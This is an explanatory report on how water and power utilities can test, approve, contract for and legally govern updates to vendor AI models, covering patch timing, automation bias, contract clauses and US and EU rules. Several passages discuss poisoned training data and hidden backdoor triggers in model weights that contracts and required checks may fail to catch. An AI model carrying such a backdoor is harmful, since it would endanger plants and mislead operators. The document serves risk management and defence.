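Security agencies and many vendors want customers to install updates quickly because attackers exploit known flaws, but plant engineers want long tests because a bad update can stop production. Good recent evidence supports both positions.

Attackers now exploit software flaws much sooner. For 2018, Google measured an average of 63 days between a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The estimate for 2025, also given in Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), is minus seven days, meaning exploitation typically began a week before a patch existed. For industrial systems, SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* gives a median of 24 days from a flaw's disclosure to a public exploit. Siemens Energy, a vendor, argued in POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months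 to Recover* (2026) that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes while utilities take months to recover. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape* tells water companies to expect the time between disclosure and exploitation to keep shrinking.

On June 10, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer lower-risk ones. Agencies have three days to fix the most severe flaws, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and security technology. The order doesn't bind private plants.

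Few plants could meet that deadline. IEC notes that many schedule patches for maintenance outages, which come quarterly, yearly or less often, and that some critical systems have no outages. PERA, which publishes advice on industrial control systems, says it is rarely advisable to install updates before the next shutdown, because they need thorough testing and put safety and production at risk. Lee adds that some equipment is certified for use only with a fixed set of software.

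Outages in November 2026 gave the engineers another argument against rushing updates. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government saw no sign that attackers had caused them. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a security executive who said emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without the full testing cycle. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. The exact causes of the outages were still unclear, so they are only suggestive evidence. CrowdStrike's faulty file in 2024 is a clearer case.

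The disagreement is smaller than it sounds because very few flaws are urgent. Researchers and vendors disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026, and attackers are known to have used 1,363 of them, or 1.4%, The Straits Times reported. At one large federal agency, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop. The figures for industrial equipment are similar. Dragos' *Launched*, which announced the company's review of 2025, reports that 3% of OT flaws needed immediate action (another Dragos page gives 2%), 71% could wait for maintenance or for other protective measures, and 27% needed no fix. About a quarter of security advisories offered no patch or other remedy, so plants had no quick fix to apply for those flaws.

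The figure of minus seven days also weakens the case for relying mainly on fast patching. If attackers start before the patch exists, a plant that installs it on the first day may already be too late. Keeping equipment out of attackers' reach helps protect it even against flaws that nobody has announced. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by the OT security consultant Patrick Miller, argues that the only timeline a plant controls is how long its equipment stays exposed to the internet, and cites a count of 134,000 industrial systems reachable online. Lee recommends private networks that only a few authorised devices can join, with a firewall that blocks known attacks on machines that can't be patched.

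For models, a plant can avoid much of the dispute by separating security fixes from changes in behaviour. The exploitation figures concern flaws in software, such as the library that loads a model file. New weights that improve a forecast by half a percentage point don't fix a security flaw, so there is no security reason to rush them. The vendor should ship the two separately, so that the plant can install the fix within days and spend the full six or seven weeks on the weights.

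The plant can check that a security fix doesn't also change the model's behaviour by running the repaired software with the old weights on a few hundred saved inputs and comparing the results with earlier ones. The results should match, except perhaps in the last decimal places. If they don't, the plant should treat the release as a slow update. This method doesn't work for a device whose firmware combines the weights and the software in one file, unless the vendor agrees to build a version with only the fix.

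Sometimes the weights themselves are the security problem, as when a vendor discovers that somebody poisoned its training data. A hurried replacement would come from the same training system that has just failed. Returning to a version from before the tampering, or running on conventional control for a few weeks, is usually safer. A plant that can run without its model can also respond to an urgent software flaw by disconnecting the machine that runs the model until it has tested the patch, which it can't do with a PLC.

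### When does human approval help?

CISA and its partners want people involved in decisions about critical operations, and say that human oversight helps catch a model's errors and keeps staff in practice. In experiments, however, people are good at catching errors when they expect them and have time to look, but poor at it when the machine is nearly always right.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automation had been consistently reliable detected far fewer of its failures than those whose automation had varied in reliability. The problem disappeared when monitoring the gauges was the volunteers' only job, but control-room staff rarely have only one job.

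Linda Skitka and colleagues tested students on a similar flight task in 1999. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid did not flag an event, the students who relied on it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid gave bad advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

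Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

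The experiment closest to plant conditions is a 2008 study by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, in which 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants generally checked too little before accepting a diagnosis, and those who followed a false one tended to have checked the least. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, though still not always enough. None of these studies tested control-room staff over months of real work, where boredom would probably worsen performance, though responsibility for the outcome might improve it.

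At the water company, a reviewer who had to approve every station's schedule would make 14,600 decisions a year. If one schedule in 1,000 were bad, the reviewer would see a bad one about every 25 days and approve roughly 1,000 good ones in between. That is close to the worst arrangement in the experiments. In a loop that corrects a chlorine dose every second, a person can't approve each correction at all.

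The company would do better to let the program accept schedules that agree with the crude forecast and the tank equation, and send a person only the few that don't. The reviewer should write down an estimate before seeing the model's figure, because it's hard to judge a number independently after reading it. The screen should show last week's demand and the current tank level next to the forecast. Refusing a schedule must also be easy, because tired people will approve it if approving takes one click and refusing takes a form and a phone call.

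Approving new versions is a better use of people, since it happens about six times a year and nobody has to decide in a hurry. It can still become routine after 20 good updates in a row. Managers can check for this by occasionally putting a spoiled version into the test system, such as one with the old scaling figures, and seeing whether the reviewer rejects it. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to scans of real luggage. If the reviewer approves the spoiled version, the company finds out without harm to the plant, and the reviewer will probably look more carefully at the next one.

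## What can a contract require of a model vendor?

A contract can require a vendor to announce each model update, let the operator refuse it, keep the old version available and pay for some of the harm if an update goes wrong. It can't make the update itself safe. Published clauses from the US electricity industry and the European Commission cover security incidents and the use of customers' data fairly thoroughly, but neither set gives an operator a clear right to refuse an ordinary update. Vendors' standard terms often let them change the product, so an operator that wants control over updates has to write those terms itself.

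### What counts as a change?

A vendor may consider monthly retraining routine maintenance and not announce it. The contract should therefore define a change as anything that could alter the model's output for the same input. It should explicitly include retraining, changes to alarm thresholds or scaling figures, a switch to a different underlying model, and changes to a hosted model whose address stays the same.

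Words such as "material" weaken the definition because the vendor usually decides what is material. In the pump example, the update that tripled the false alarms lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which many vendors would call minor.

The European Commission's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) for public buyers defined a "substantial modification" as any change after delivery that affected the system's compliance with the clauses or altered its intended purpose. The Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) count such a change only if the supplier had not foreseen or planned it in its initial conformity assessment, the check it makes before delivery. A vendor that lists monthly retraining in that assessment can apparently retrain every month without making a substantial modification. It would still break the contract if accuracy fell below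 the agreed level, so the water company should insist on a level for each station, not just an average.

To check compliance, an operator can compare the hash of each on-site file with that of the last announced version, or resend saved inputs to a hosted model and compare the outputs. If the vendor's own supplier changes something without the vendor knowing, the hash check won't help, but resending saved inputs may reveal the change to the operator before the vendor learns of it.

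### Notice, refusal and a fixed version

The water company needs six to seven weeks to test a new demand model, so it should ask for 60 days' notice of any model change. The notice should include the reason for the change and the test results for each station. Urgent security fixes can be exempt if they don't change the model's weights or settings.

Besides requiring notice of updates, the contract should let the operator refuse them and guarantee that a fixed version stays available for a stated period, such as 12 months. Without the right to refuse, the operator can do little with the notice, and the vendor could defeat that right by switching off the old version.

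Vendors can fairly object to the cost of supporting old versions. If a vendor releases a version every month and lets each customer stay on any of them for a year, it has to maintain about 12 versions and fix every security flaw in all of them. The vendor would spend less if it chose one release a year as a long-term version and supported it for 24 months. It would then maintain two long-term versions and the newest monthly one, and customers would have a year to move from one long-term version to the next. The 24-month limit also discourages operators from keeping a model too long, which protects them because a model that nobody updates will drift.

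To let the operator test an update to an on-site model, the vendor should deliver the new file before the change date and allow a second copy on a test machine at no charge. For a hosted model, the vendor should offer the new version at a separate address while the old one stays in service. The European Commission's clauses require the supplier to test the system in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks, but only before delivery. An operator can extend this duty to every later version.

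### Other clauses that affect updates

| Clause | What it should state | How the operator can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBOM | A current list with every version, including the hash of the weights | Compare the hash with the file | The vendor signs a list that is wrong |
| Incidents and bad outputs | Notice within 24 hours of a breach, or of evidence that the model can give dangerous advice | Review the vendor's fault log every year | The vendor hasn't noticed, or waits until it is certain |
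| Plant data | No training for other customers without written consent; deletion when the contract ends | Ask for evidence of deletion; plant canaries | Subcontractors keep copies, or weights already reflect the data |
| Working without the vendor | The product runs for at least 30 days with the connection cut | Cut the connection once a year | An online licence check fails on day 31 |
| Switching AI off | The operator can disable each AI feature and keep the rest of the product | Switch it off in the acceptance test and after each update | An update turns it on again |
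| Subcontractors | The same duties for every company that trains, hosts or supplies the model | Read the relevant parts of their contracts | A large model maker refuses |
| Audit | Access to training and release records once a year and after an incident | Send an independent auditor | The auditor sees a few good days |
| Support period | Security fixes for a stated number of years | Compare the vendor's published end dates with the contract | The vendor closes |
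| Escrow of weights | An independent agent holds the weights, scaling figures and loading software, with a licence to use them if the vendor fails | Have the agent reproduce saved forecasts every year | The copy is old, or the vendor doesn't own the underlying model |

Clauses on whether the system works offline and whether its AI can be switched off are especially valuable because the operator can test them without trusting anybody. Escrow is often unnecessary for a small on-site model. The water company can keep the file of its demand model, provided its licence lets it continue using the model after the vendor closes. If it wants someone else to retrain the model, it also needs the training program and data.

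### What do security agencies tell operators to demand?

In section 2.3 of their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners set out six things that operators should demand of OT vendors or settle with them:

- a contract that obliges the vendor to give explicit details of its AI features
- a list of software components, and an account of where the models come from and who hosts them
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
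- a data policy that states where plant data go, how the vendor protects them and whether it may train on them
- an answer on whether the product can run on site or without constant access to the vendor's cloud
- conditions for switching AI features on and off, with the operator in control

The demand for notice of improper advice goes beyond ordinary security practice. Vendors commonly disclose security flaws, but a model that misjudges a worn bearing may have no such flaw. None of the six demands mentions notice of a model update or a right to refuse one, so an operator could obtain all six and still have its model replaced without notice or consent. The agencies also recommend security clauses in cloud contracts and proof that the vendor carries out regular security audits, but these measures and the six demands are all voluntary.

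The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and its partners, who updated their supply-chain guidance in March 2026, suggest further terms for third-party AI services. NCSC-NZ's list of these terms includes audit rights, limits on training with the customer's data, separate cloud residencies (presumably a defined place for each customer's data), a written division of security tasks and continuity requirements. A plant could use the continuity requirements, the terms most relevant to updates, to make the vendor keep a working version in service throughout a change.

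### Do published clauses mention model updates?

| | EEI (2026) | European Commission (2025) | IEC 62443-2-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a model update | No | No | No |
| Right to refuse a model update | Unclear | No | No, but the owner can decline a security patch |
| Limits on training with customer data | Yes | Yes | No, only confidentiality |
| Fresh check after a major change | Testing and monitoring as the customer defines them | Yes, by the supplier | For security patches |

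The Edison Electric Institute (EEI) represents investor-owned electric companies in the United States. In June, EEI published the fourth version of its *Model Procurement Contract Language Addressing Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which added sections on AI and cloud services. The contractor must list the AI technology it uses and revise the list every year or when material changes require it. The contractor must also get the customer's written consent before using any AI technology. A customer could argue that a new underlying model requires new consent, but the argument is much weaker for a retrained version of a model the customer has already approved.

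Under EEI's terms, a contractor that discovers an unauthorised change to an AI system's algorithms must stop using the system for that customer and report the change immediately. This is a good rule against attackers, but the customer needs a fallback for when the forecasts stop. The rule doesn't cover an honest update that performs badly, because the vendor authorised it. EEI also asks for 180 days' notice before a contractor changes the countries from which it services a product, but a power company could still receive no notice of a new model.

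EEI's clauses also require contractors to disclose and remove "backdoors", but define these as ways to bypass a login. A hidden trigger in a forecasting model doesn't bypass a login, so the definition doesn't cover it. A buyer that wants a promise about such triggers has to add one to the contract, and even an honest vendor can promise only that it doesn't know of any.

The European Commission's clauses define the AI system to include any new versions, so the supplier's duties continue after an update. A substantial modification requires updated documents and a new conformity assessment, which the supplier carries out itself, and gives the buyer a right to another audit. The buyer pays for the audit, including a reasonable fee for the supplier's time, but owes the supplier nothing if the auditor finds a breach. The clauses also call for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system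 in a safe state. They set no notice period for updates. The Commission describes the text as a working document without official status. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the 2025 revision as minor and its commentary as little help in putting the clauses into practice.

IEC 62443-2-4, part of the same series as the patching rules for industrial systems, sets out security services that integrators and maintenance contractors can offer a plant. A vendor that only sells a finished product would not count as a maintenance contractor, but one that retrains a model after handover probably would, even if the model runs off-site, because IEC's definition of a control system can include off-site components.

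Under the standard, a contractor must be able to tell the owner which security patches it has approved and why it rejected others. If the owner decides not to install an approved patch, the contractor must offer another way to reduce the risk. IEC defines a security patch as a software update relevant to a component's security, which can include one that makes the component more reliable. A court might accept that new model weights fit this definition, but it would be much easier to state in the contract that the patch rules also apply to model updates.

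### What do vendors' own terms allow?

Siemens' *Base Terms International* (2024) allow Siemens to issue updates and make the customer responsible for installing them. This suits a cautious operator with an on-site model, because the operator can choose when to install each update. Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2026) change the customer's agreement for AI services, defined as those Siemens identifies as using AI. If the two conflict, the AI terms prevail unless an order or signed amendment expressly states otherwise. An operator should therefore put its clause on model changes in the order itself, where a standard document can't override it, and apply the clause to every model, whether or not the vendor labels the product as AI.

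An undated Polish copy of Siemens' terms for its Industrial Edge software, *Warunki uzupełniające dotyczące Industrial Edge*, lets Siemens change the terms without notice, but the new terms take effect only when the customer renews, unless the customer agrees to them sooner. The same rule would be sensible for new model versions.

In its *ASL Subscription Terms* (2018), AVEVA, a British maker of industrial software, promised six months' notice before withdrawing a hosted application, but it could update, revise or discontinue the functionality of its content at any time. A customer might therefore have had no warning that an application's answers were about to change. These terms predate AVEVA's AI assistant, which answers questions about plant data, and current contracts may differ. In its standard AI terms for suppliers, AVEVA (2026) counts both its inputs to a supplier's AI system and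 the resulting outputs as AVEVA's data. Its customers could reasonably ask AVEVA for the same treatment.

Makers of general-purpose models can retire them after the notice periods described earlier. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic excluded indirect losses and capped most other liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. AWS states in its service terms that its AI services are not intended for critical systems whose failure could cause serious injury or property damage. The vendor of a maintenance assistant can rarely recover more from the model's maker than these terms allow, so it has good reason not to offer its own customers more.

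### A clause for the water company

The water company could propose this clause to its vendors:

A contract can define a model change as any change that could alter an output for the same input, including retraining, new settings and a new underlying model. It can require the vendor to give 60 days' written notice of each model change, with a copy or connection for testing. It can also let the company refuse a change, in which case the vendor must keep the existing version in service, with security fixes, for 12 months after the notice. For each unannounced model change, the contract can require the vendor to credit the company with one month's fee.

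The clause should work well for the demand model, which runs on the company's own equipment, because the company holds the old file and can refuse an update by not installing it. Under the fixed credit in the fourth paragraph, the company only has to show that the model changed, not that the change caused harm. The credit should be modest, because courts in some countries may refuse to enforce one that is far out of proportion to the customer's interest.

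The clause fails when a maintenance assistant runs on a model that its maker retires. Suppose the maker gives 60 days' notice, and the vendor needs 25 days to adapt its product to a replacement. The company receives notice on day 25, and its 60 days run until day 85, but the old model stops on day 60. For 25 days the company has either no assistant or one it hasn't accepted. The third paragraph helps even less, because the vendor owes the company a model that no longer exists. If the assistant costs $24,000 a year, a refund for those 25 days comes to about $1,640.

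A fifth paragraph would solve most of this:

> 5. If the product depends on a third party's model, the vendor will offer the company a replacement to test at least 90 days before the earliest retirement date the third party has published. If the company refuses the replacement, it may end the contract without charge.

For a product built on one of Anthropic's models, the vendor can work from the dates Anthropic publishes, which gives the company its 60 days for testing and a month to spare. If the maker publishes no date, or a government cuts off a model overnight, as happened to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the fifth paragraph doesn't help, and the technicians would have to go back to the manuals.

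### Can a small operator get these terms?

Small operators often have no chance to negotiate. Under Siemens' *Universal Customer Agreement* (2024), a customer can accept the terms by clicking a button or by using the product, and a customer who disagrees must not use the product. Even large power companies can fail to get the terms they ask for. EEI repeats a remark from the rationale for the US grid security standard that obtaining specific controls in a contract "may not be feasible". Some purchases, for example in an emergency, involve no contract. NERC's *Procurement Language* recommends documenting these purchases and assessing their risks separately.

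Buying jointly can give utilities more bargaining power. A vendor can easily turn away one utility that pays $24,000 a year, but 50 of them together are worth $1.2 million a year. A group can also share the cost of one lawyer and one test laboratory. It still has to negotiate for the right clause. Access' *Terms and Conditions* (2026), filed by a business software company under G-Cloud, the British public sector's framework for buying cloud services, allows the company to change or discontinue features at any time. The company has to make only reasonable efforts to give notice of material changes. In earlier rounds of G-Cloud, the government's contract overrode the supplier's terms where the two conflicted. That priority is probably the most useful thing a joint buyer can secure.

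Standard clauses save small operators the cost of drafting their own, and industries have shared them for years. The American Gas Association (AGA, 2017) based a tool for its members on the Energy Sector Control Systems Working Group's *Cybersecurity Procurement Language for Energy Delivery Systems* (2014). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) refers water utilities to sample language from the Energy Department and recommends contractual deadlines for incident notices, with penalties for vendors that miss them. Private companies are also borrowing from the European clauses, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. There seems to be no public count of how often vendors accept such clauses.

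Copying a long set of clauses can also waste effort. Alrich (2019), a consultant on grid security, argued that EEI's first version would lead power companies to spend heavily on a few threats, neglect others that were as serious, and pay to reduce some risks that didn't apply to them. The criticism still seems fair for a water company with three engineers, which could spend months negotiating background checks without asking who may retrain the model.

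Certification lets many customers rely on one inspection. Independent bodies assess companies against IEC standards, and IEC itself doesn't certify anyone. A certificate can show that a contractor has a process for testing and announcing patches, but not that the contractor followed it for a particular model.

### Damages and insurance

Damages can't restore the water supply after a bad update, and they often don't cover the financial loss either. If the water company pays $60,000 a year for its demand model and a bad update costs it $2 million in repairs and water tankers, a liability cap of one year's fees lets it recover at most 3% of that loss. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer wrote that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia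 let its gross negligence claim go ahead. Caps often don't protect a vendor that was grossly negligent, but gross negligence is hard to prove when a model merely forecast badly.

An operator can ask for a higher liability cap that applies only if the vendor breaks the clause on model changes. The vendor may agree to this more readily than to a higher cap for all claims, because it can avoid the liability by giving notice. The operator also needs records of the model's version, inputs and outputs, or it won't be able to prove which update caused the loss.

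Insurance can pay far more than a vendor, but payment can take years. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance after NotPetya, and its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in May 2023, and the last insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks. Many cyber policies also exclude physical damage, so a plant should ask its insurer whether its policy covers a pump or boiler damaged by a bad model update.

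Insurers can also push operators towards better controls, since they ask about them before selling a policy. An operator that answers inaccurately can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, because the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to the cancellation. An operator should therefore check that automatic promotion is off before telling its insurer that an engineer approves every model update.

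A small utility that can negotiate only two or three terms should ask for notice of every model change, a version that stays fixed for a year, and the power to switch the AI off. If the vendor refuses all of them, the utility can still choose a product that runs from a file on its own equipment, which lets it keep an older version without anyone's permission.

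## What does the law already require?

Neither US nor EU law has a general rule that a vendor must announce a model update or that an operator must approve one. Existing rules cover parts of the problem, such as checking where software came from, managing suppliers and reporting attacks. The EU's AI Act will add duties for some infrastructure models, but not until December 2027. This was the position in December 2026:

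| Rule | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's CIP-013-2 and CIP-010-4 | Companies that own or run the main North American grid | In force |
| Versions of both for virtual machines | The same companies | Approved; take effect in 2028 |
| CIP-013-4 | The same companies | Proposed |
| NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large companies in energy, water and other sectors | In force through national laws, in Germany since December 6, 2025 |
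| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | In force since September 11, 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | The same makers | From December 11, 2027 |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | Vendors and operators of high-risk AI | From December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products | Mostly the makers | From August 2, 2028 |

### Do the North American grid rules cover weights?

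NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards bind power companies but not their vendors. The two standards that matter most for updates apply to computer systems that NERC rates as high or medium impact, such as those in large control centres.

CIP-013 requires a written plan for supply-chain risk. The plan must explain how the company assesses vendors before buying, and how it will handle incident notices, known vulnerabilities, remote access and software checks. The standard does not cover the contract's actual terms or the vendor's performance, so a company can comply even if the vendor refuses every clause it asks for.

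CIP-010 covers changes to the systems themselves. The company must keep a list of each system's operating system or firmware, application software, custom software, open network ports and security patches, and must authorise any change to these items. Before installing new firmware, commercial or open-source software, or a patch, it must verify who supplied the file and that nobody has altered it. The company may install the file unchecked if the supplier offers no way to verify it, such as a signature or hash.

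Neither standard mentions weights, so the answer depends on how an update arrives:

| Update | Does CIP-010's check of source and integrity apply? |
|---|---|
| New firmware or software version with the weights inside | Yes |
| New weights file for unchanged software | Unclear, because the list names software and the weights are data that the software reads |
| New version of a model built specially for the company | Probably not, because the check leaves out custom software |
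| Hosted model changed behind the same address | No, because the company installs nothing |

A power company can treat a separate weights file as software and avoid the argument over whether it is. This adds little more than a hash check. CIP-010 also requires companies to test changes to high-impact systems before using them, but the tests look for damage to security controls, so a model that performs worse than before could still pass.

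NERC's standards don't fit hosted models well. They protect equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A hosted model that forecasts tomorrow's demand will usually fall outside that definition. If the grid depends on a hosted model from minute to minute, the power company may have to prove compliance for computers it doesn't own. NERC opened a drafting project on cloud services in 2023.

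Other revisions are further along. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves NERC's standards and can enforce them. In September 2025, after its audit staff had found several gaps in companies' plans, FERC gave NERC until March 18, 2027, to close gaps in the supply-chain standards (FERC, 2025). Fortress Information Security's *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk* reports that NERC has proposed a new version that deals with deadlines for reassessing risks and with other devices on the same protected network. A server that runs an advisory model could be one of those devices.

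FERC had also proposed making companies validate the information vendors give them, but dropped the idea after hearing objections. A company may therefore accept a vendor's component list without checking it.

FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised standards for systems that run on virtual machines. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) reports that they start in 2028. The new definitions concern virtual machines and shared hardware, so they don't settle whether model weights are software. FERC (2026) separately approved new security controls for low-impact systems, but CIP-013 still doesn't cover them.

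### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of essential services, which each member country turns into national law. It requires companies to manage the risks from their direct suppliers, including each supplier's vulnerabilities and how securely it develops its products. After a serious incident, the company must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally file a final report within a month. For essential companies, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

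These duties also cover hosted models, because they concern the company's relationship with its supplier as well as what it installs. But NIS2 doesn't prescribe a specific check for model updates, so the same auditor might accept a sensible procedure from one German utility and a weaker one from another.

The Cyber Resilience Act now requires the vendor, as the maker of a product, to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security within 24 hours. This applies even to products already on the market. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A backdoor in a model's weights seems to fit that definition, but an update that forecasts badly without any malicious change does not.

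From December 2027, makers must also provide free security updates throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must ship security updates separately from changes to features. This would let a plant install an urgent fix without also accepting new weights. The act generally favours automatic security updates, but its preamble exempts products for industrial settings where an automatic update could disrupt operations.

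The act covers a hosted model that is part of a product if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without the model, and if the product's maker designed the model or is responsible for it. The act generally does not cover a hosted service that a plant buys separately.

### Which infrastructure models are high-risk?

The AI Act's strictest duties for infrastructure apply to AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, defines a safety component as a component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. According to the regulation's preamble, AI meant only to optimise performance or assist users has no safety function.

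The Commission's draft guidelines add the condition that the operator must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The operator does not have to tell the vendor that it has this status, though it can ask for a compliant product when it buys. The same model could therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at another, and the vendor might not know where it is high-risk.

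The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page draws fine distinctions in its examples. A system that detects anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability, load distribution or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. A system that warns the control centre of an approaching outage as one of several precautions is also not high-risk. A vendor could describe the same product in any of these ways. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading.

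In its draft examples, the Commission counts an AI pressure sensor for water as high-risk. It excludes energy-demand forecasts used to optimise a power grid, and maintenance predictions for gas pipelines with independent safety systems. By analogy, the water company's demand model would probably not be high-risk, even though it could empty 40 tanks in the earlier example. The company could still argue that the model is high-risk because its failure endangers people.

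The July amendment moved AI in machinery, including factory machinery, out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules by August 2, 2028.

### When is an update a "substantial modification"?

The vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical records, and make the system accurate and secure, including by taking measures against poisoning. Before selling the system, the vendor carries out a conformity assessment. For most infrastructure models, the vendor does this assessment itself.

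The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The vendor can therefore cover planned retraining in the first assessment. If it states there that it will retrain the pump-fault model every month and keep false alarms between 0.05% and 0.15%, a version at 0.12% is within the plan, but the version that tripled false alarms to 0.3% is not. That version needs a new assessment if it no longer meets the accuracy requirements.

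This gives vendors a reason to describe their plans broadly. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who must do the reassessment later. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and don't count. It considers three changes to a system that ranks job applicants, namely routine retraining, a lower shortlist cut-off and a vendor's switch to a newer underlying model, and finds that each could either count or not.

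CERRE also describes a hospital where one vendor recalibrates a model that scores patients' risk before surgery. The vendor's plan covers the change, which makes the scores more accurate. But two other vendors' systems use those scores to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds, and the new scores may fall outside the range those vendors tested. The patient may be less safe even though no single system has changed substantially. Plants have the same problem whenever one vendor's forecast feeds another vendor's controls.

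An operator that substantially modifies a vendor's model takes over the vendor's legal duties. This could discourage utilities from taking the useful precaution of fine-tuning a model on clean data to weaken a possible backdoor, because they might become the model's legal provider.

The new timetable exempts many existing models. A high-risk system already on the market before December 2, 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly after that date, and the vendor can keep selling new copies of the same type and model. A major redesign completed and put on the market on December 1 is also exempt, but the full rules apply if this happens on December 4. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

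The AI Act's preamble treats a "significant change" as equivalent to a substantial modification. This is hard to apply to older models because they never had a first assessment in which the vendor could have planned its retraining. Vendors will probably argue that ordinary retraining doesn't change a model's design. They also have a reason to avoid improvements that would end an older model's exemption.

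### One update, sent to Germany and Texas

Suppose a vendor sells a model that reads voltage and frequency measurements, warns control rooms when the grid is becoming unstable and recommends which power flows to change. The model went on sale in 2026, and a transmission company in Germany and another in Texas run it on their own servers. In January 2028 the vendor retrains the model on the past year's data, lowers the alarm threshold and pushes the new weights to both companies.

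In Germany, the model looks high-risk under the Commission's draft example on grid stability, provided the company is a designated critical entity. But the model predates December 2027, so the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only if the update significantly changes its design. Retraining alone probably doesn't, but the lower threshold is harder to judge because it changes when people act. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly exempts older products, except from its reporting duties. The company must still manage the risk under NIS2 and run a certified information-security system, which includes change control.

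NERC's standards apply in Texas even though most of the state has its own grid. If the company's system is high or medium impact and the weights count as software, the company must authorise the change and check the file's source and integrity. Another NERC standard, TOP-010, requires transmission operators to have a procedure for addressing the quality of the analysis they use to assess the grid in real time. This standard probably covers the model if the model feeds that assessment.

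| Task | Germany | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the update | No general duty | No general duty |
| Check the file's source and integrity | The company, by a method it chooses | The company, if weights count as software and the vendor offers a method |
| Check that the model still works well | The vendor, if the update ends the exemption | The company, if it uses the model to assess the grid in real time |
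| Report an attack | The vendor and the company | The company |

Texas law adds little. A 2021 state law restricts contracts that give companies tied to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia access to critical infrastructure, so it could exclude a vendor because of its owners. The state's AI law, in force since January 2026, mainly bans AI meant for certain harmful purposes and has no rules on updates.

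The largest gap in the law in both places concerns updates made in good faith that make the model worse. If the new threshold triples the false alarms, the vendor may have broken no rule in either country. In Texas, if the vendor hosts the model, even the check of source and integrity is no longer required. None of the required checks is likely to find a backdoor with a secret trigger.

### Approving changes in advance, as for medical devices

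The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the same problem with medical AI, because a maker that needed new approval for every retraining would seldom retrain. In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve predetermined change control plans. The maker submits a plan with the device and, once the FDA approves it, can make the listed changes without a new application.

FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan have three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second sets out how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release each version, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The device must keep its intended use.

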